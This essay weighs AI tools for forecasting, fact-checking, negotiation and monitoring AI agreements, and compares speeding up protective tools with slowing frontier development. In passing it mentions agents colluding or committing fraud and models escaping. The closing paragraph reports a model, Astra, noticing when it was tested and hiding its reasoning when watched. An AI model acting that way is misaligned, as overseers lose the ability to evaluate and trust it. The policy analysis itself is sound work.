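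- Parties use a commitment tool mostly to make threats.
- In tests with known answers, the tool persuades people of false claims as easily as true ones.
- Most users stay with the tool long after independent tests have shown that a rival is clearly more accurate.
- After several months, users do worse without the tool than they did before they had it, and they can't tell when its advice is wrong.

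A tool can show one of these signs and still be worth keeping. If doctors find fewer growths than before when working without AI, but many more with it, patients may be better off overall. The fair comparison is with what people would use instead, which may be a worse chatbot or a partisan website.

The most serious misuse would be the hardest to detect. People using a confidential matchmaking system to plot a coup wouldn't reveal it in a user survey, so a lack of reported abuse would be weak evidence that the system was safe. Its builders would need to decide before launch who could inspect it and what evidence of abuse would lead them to shut it down.

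## Which tools should come first, and how does this compare with other ways to reduce risk?

Qureshi recommends tools that companies are likely to neglect, that do little to advance dangerous capabilities, and that help good uses more than bad ones. It is also worth checking whether developers can score a tool's output to tell if it works, and whether someone whose decisions matter would use it. A tool that fails either test could achieve nothing, even if it meets Qureshi's three criteria.

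The main kinds of tool do roughly as follows:

| Tool | Would companies neglect it? | Does it add little to dangerous capabilities? | Does it help good uses more than bad? | Can developers score it? | Would someone important use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Partly | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, up to about a year ahead | Traders do, officials rarely |
| Fact-checking | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, on X |
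| Group deliberation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only by approval | A few councils |
| Negotiation aids | Only for politics and treaties | Mostly | Unclear | In simulations | Only if the other side agrees |
| Monitoring of agreements | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes, once there is an agreement |
| Policy and strategic analysis | Partly | Doubtful | Unclear | Barely | Yes |

Some tests should count more than others. A tool that nobody important uses is worth almost nothing, however well it does on the other tests. An outside effort is still worthwhile, though less valuable, if companies would supply part of the tool anyway.

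### Judgements open to dispute

Forecasting is the easiest of these tools to score, but companies already compete to forecast whatever traders will pay for. They neglect forecasting the effects of policies, which is also the work most likely to make AI agents better planners. Forecasting could reasonably rank anywhere from the top of the list to near the bottom, with a lower rank the more seriously one takes this spillover.

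X already builds its own fact-checker, so the neglected work is on other tools. Forethought has sketched a version of Community Notes for the whole internet, and a tool that highlights sentences that are persuasive but misleading or that misrepresent the work they cite. Whether anyone important would use such tools depends on how many users the tools need. Rose Hadshar's *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) argues that much of the benefit of tracing claims to their origin, or tracking who is reliable, comes only when people widely trust and use the tools. Automated analysis of public sources could be valuable even if only journalists had it. Tools that need few users have a large advantage when time is short.

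Negotiation aids could help either side of a bargain, or both sides at the expense of everyone else, so their balance of good and bad uses is listed as unclear in the table. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter expects AI agents to take over much of the negotiating, contracting and trading that people do now. If this goes badly, agents might collude or commit fraud while humans drop out altogether. The commenter thinks well-behaved agents are necessary but not enough, and would also build shared infrastructure, including more secure hardware and software. Individual companies have much less reason to pay for this infrastructure than for a negotiator that gets them better prices.

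Monitoring tools can only be partly scored because nobody knows every way to cheat. Developers can have a team hide forbidden training runs in a company's records and count how many the system finds, but a government might hide its runs better than the team did. Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a system checks 1,000 records, of which 10 show a real violation. If it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, it raises about 59 alarms, only 9 of them real, so people would have to investigate alarms before accusing anyone. Monitoring can also turn into surveillance. Qureshi's answer is structured transparency, which means controlling the flow of information so that each party can detect a specific threat, such as someone building a weapon, and learn little else.

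Policy and strategic analysis is the most awkward case. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden asks for tools that can analyse threats or policies flexibly and on a growing scale. He would exclude a program that only found and combined randomised trials of medical treatments, because automating that perfectly would hardly speed up strategic work. Ministers and executives would probably like the more ambitious kind of tool, since they could ask it questions directly. But nobody can score its advice, so high demand could lead people to rely on a bad adviser.

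On these judgements, monitoring agreements and checking sources for institutions look like the best places to start, followed by forecasting the effects of particular policies. Analysis tools could begin with tasks whose results people can check, such as finding evidence that a report left out. Deliberation tools are safe and neglected, but they need a public body that has promised to act on the results.

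### Rival lists

Finnveden's favourites in 2024 were forecasting benchmarks, automatic question generation, and early work with AI companies and, eventually, governments. He expected that a good benchmark would motivate developers for a long time and show important people what AI could do. Two years later, the best systems roughly match superforecasters on short-range questions, so another benchmark of that kind would add little. Tests of long-range and conditional forecasts are still scarce.

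The less noticed half of his list concerns how people share AI findings and decide whether to trust them. He says he wrote less about this because of how the essay came about, not because he thinks it matters less. One idea is a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to inform decisions, or checks whether other departments' AI systems are really truth-seeking. Another is to have several technically skilled evaluators with different political affiliations, so that as many people as possible have one they can trust.

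Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer a broad portfolio. In their main paper for Forethought, they match their three groups of tools to three steps: identifying the dangers and possible strategies, agreeing on a strategy, and carrying it out. Besides spreading risk, a portfolio helps because these steps depend on each other. A forecast is of little use to companies that can't reach an agreement, and an agreement to improve safety is of little use if nobody can do the research. But this doesn't settle which tools a funder with $1 million should support first.

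The reader who argued on Forethought's newsletter that most of the work is checking seems to be Oliver Sourbut, since the comment links to an essay on his website. He treats good public reasoning as roughly the product of how much people try to understand and how well they can. If 20 per cent of people try and half of those succeed, 10 per cent end up well informed. A tool that doubled the success rate would raise this to 20 per cent, and so would anything that doubled the number who try. He thinks that when people feel threatened, or can't tell what is true amid so much noise, they stop trying and defend their own side instead.

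The same essay appears under Goldhaber's name in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*. It argues for a full epistemic stack, the claim-tracing technology that the Future of Life Foundation also wants to build. Once one person has traced a claim to its source, nobody else has to repeat the work, which makes the technology attractive but gives companies little reason to pay for it. According to the essay, the hardest part will probably be getting people to use it.

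In a discussion of *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, what appears to be Douglas's reply suggests that the best tools might have to go beyond better reasoning and give people "some kinds of direct influence and power". He adds that he is confused about how true or central this is, and he gives no example. One might be a residents' assembly whose AI-drafted statement becomes council policy unless the council votes it down. The residents would no longer depend on finding an important user, but people would have much more reason to manipulate the tool.

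Two comments in the same discussion apply to all these lists. One is that a focus on AI may be premature, because Community Notes, the most successful recent example, started with a simple algorithm. The other is that better tools might produce a few well-coordinated factions that are each peaceful internally but wrong about something crucial and hostile to the others. That risk is a reason to favour tools that reward agreement across groups over tools that help a group organise itself.

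Finnveden mainly has a small number of powerful decision-makers in mind as users, Sourbut anyone who reads the news, and Douglas citizens who lack power. A few executives can adopt a tool in months, while the public may need many years. So Finnveden's list makes more sense if dangerous AI is close, and the other two appeal more the further away it is.

### Tools aimed at one danger

General tools compete for the same people and money as risk-targeted ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, made up of 6 percentage points from misaligned AI, 2 from engineered pandemics and 2 from wars and coups. A general tool that reduced all three risks by 3 per cent would remove 0.3 points. To match that, a pathogen monitor would have to cut the risk of engineered pandemics by 15 per cent, but an alignment tool would only have to cut the risk from misaligned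 AI by 5 per cent.

General tools can help with dangers that nobody has identified yet, but many things have to go right for them to reduce risk. Someone has to ask for the forecast, believe it and act on it, and rivals may have to act too. By contrast, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA can block a dangerous order without anyone having to persuade a government official first.

The three risk-targeted tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt emphasise do very differently on the five tests:

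- Automated alignment research has obvious users, because AI companies need it. But it is the most likely to speed up dangerous AI, and much of it is hard to score. Its value depends on automating safety research early enough, compared with research on making AI more capable. Companies don't neglect it entirely. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety.
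- Information security is the least neglected. La Nación also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. AI that finds weaknesses helps attackers as well as defenders, so a lot depends on who gets it first. Good security could stop powerful models from being copied or from escaping. It could also make rivals more willing to slow down, since they would worry less about thieves catching up.
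- Pathogen monitoring passes nearly every test. It contributes little to AI research, companies have weak reasons to pay for it, and inspectors can score a screening system by placing fake orders. What it needs is a government to require it. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, noted that the United States now had a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the most important applications to fall within their three groups, but they don't rank the groups. 80,000 Hours comes a little closer to a ranking by telling readers they might do even more good in one of its top-priority areas than by working on decision-making tools. It discusses automated alignment and pathogen detection in its profiles on power-seeking AI and pandemics.

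Pathogen monitoring should probably be funded before most of the general tools, because it prevents harm much more directly. Automated alignment research is harder to rank. It addresses what may be the largest danger, but an outside funder would have to find work that the companies aren't doing and that doesn't help them build more capable systems. Anyone who expects a sudden intelligence explosion should still lean towards it.

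### Is speeding up easier than slowing down?

In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons for speeding up protective tools instead of slowing down dangerous ones. Almost everyone can support a useful tool, but trying to delay a technology puts people in conflict with those working on it. Speeding up is also easier, because one developer can create a tool, whereas if someone persuades an investor or company to hold back, another may take its place. Qureshi adds that a new tool doesn't threaten powerful companies' profits.

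Building these tools requires no consensus, but using them often does. A team can build a treaty-monitoring system on its own, but the system protects nobody until two rivals agree to use it. The tools that one party can use alone, such as a forecasting tool for a single ministry, mostly do the least to reduce racing.

A slowdown that worked would also achieve more. Speeding up a tool by three months improves the odds for that tool, while delaying the danger by three months improves them for every protective tool at once. In the earlier worked example, a tool had a 40 per cent chance of arriving before the danger. If d is the delay to the danger in months, and nobody speeds up the tool, the chance becomes

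Φ((d − 3) / 12)

A six-week delay raises it to about 45 per cent, and a one-year delay to about 77 per cent. These figures assume that the slowdown doesn't also delay the tool. That is reasonable for tools that work with existing models, which would stay available, but not for tools that need better ones.

AI companies have shown that they can slow down a little on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its biggest training run because its Astra model was so good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says the pause lasted a few weeks and gave OpenAI time to tighten security and run more tests. Anthropic then went further without an incident to prompt it. According to La Nación, it postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a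 trial rule that for 14 days after a new model finishes training, nobody may use it to research the next model's capabilities.

These pauses show that slowing down doesn't always need consensus, but also that one company can do little alone. If a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for three, it delays the danger by two months at most. Rodriguez points out that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez also says that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

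Governments don't need the industry's consent either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. But these measures restricted who could use finished models and didn't stop either company from training its next model.

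### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about AI that automates AI research. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures within days, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

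The letter's signatories didn't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for coordination later. The letter is still striking support for the main idea behind coordination tools, because people who build frontier AI named a lack of tools as a reason they can't slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

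Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If that is exactly right, monitoring won't be enough, because each company would rather race even when it is certain that the other has slowed down. But many of the people in charge say they would slow down if everyone did. The following invented payoffs to one company describe that case:

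| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down gives the company 10p on average and racing gives it 8p + 4(1 − p), so slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to slow down will race, but it will slow down if a monitoring system raises that estimate to 90 per cent. If racing past a cautious rival were worth 12 instead of 8, making it the best result, slowing down would never be better, however good the monitoring. The companies would then need penalties as well as information. How useful monitoring would be therefore depends on whether executives mean what they say.

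### Would a slowdown need these tools?

Since October 2026, the debate has moved from whether to slow AI development towards how to do it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on 18 November, sets out a detailed plan. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and the companies would then move computing power from making AI more capable to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

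OpenAI has suggested a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published this figure for its base models over time and proposed it as a way to help pace frontier AI development. Companies could compare this single number, but it wouldn't capture what a model gains from later training.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, and regulators who can block the training of models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a model could produce its own successor without human involvement, compared with 14 days under Anthropic's rule.

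Most of these measures rely on human auditors, regulators and on-site evaluators. A slowdown within one country could start without any new AI tool, although AI could help auditors review very large records of computing use. Companies that wanted to agree among themselves would first have to deal with antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for this kind of cooperation.

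The case for AI monitoring is much stronger if a slowdown has to include China, and commentators disagree about whether it does. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow its research and stay ahead because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so the United States might not need an agreement before slowing down. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require a deal with China.

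These positions are compatible, because the United States could perhaps slow down for months without an agreement but still need one to slow down for years. Amodei himself warns that authoritarian governments might break a deal in secret, and China and the United States seem very unlikely to let each other's evaluators work in their laboratories. They might accept an AI arms inspector where they would refuse a foreign official. Human diplomats could probably negotiate the terms without AI, since there would be few parties, so a long slowdown would need AI most for monitoring.

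Rivals could get stuck if they need the tools to slow down but can't build the tools in time without slowing down. Short delays by a single company or country offer a way out, because they don't depend on the tools and could give developers some of the time they need.

What the parties agree to limit also matters. Amodei has suggested checkpoints at which a model that reached a certain level of capability could advance only with evidence that it was safe. But Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. No negotiation or monitoring tool can enforce a safety threshold that nobody knows how to measure. Auditors can count chips and hours of computing far more reliably, which is a good reason to build tools for monitoring computing power first.
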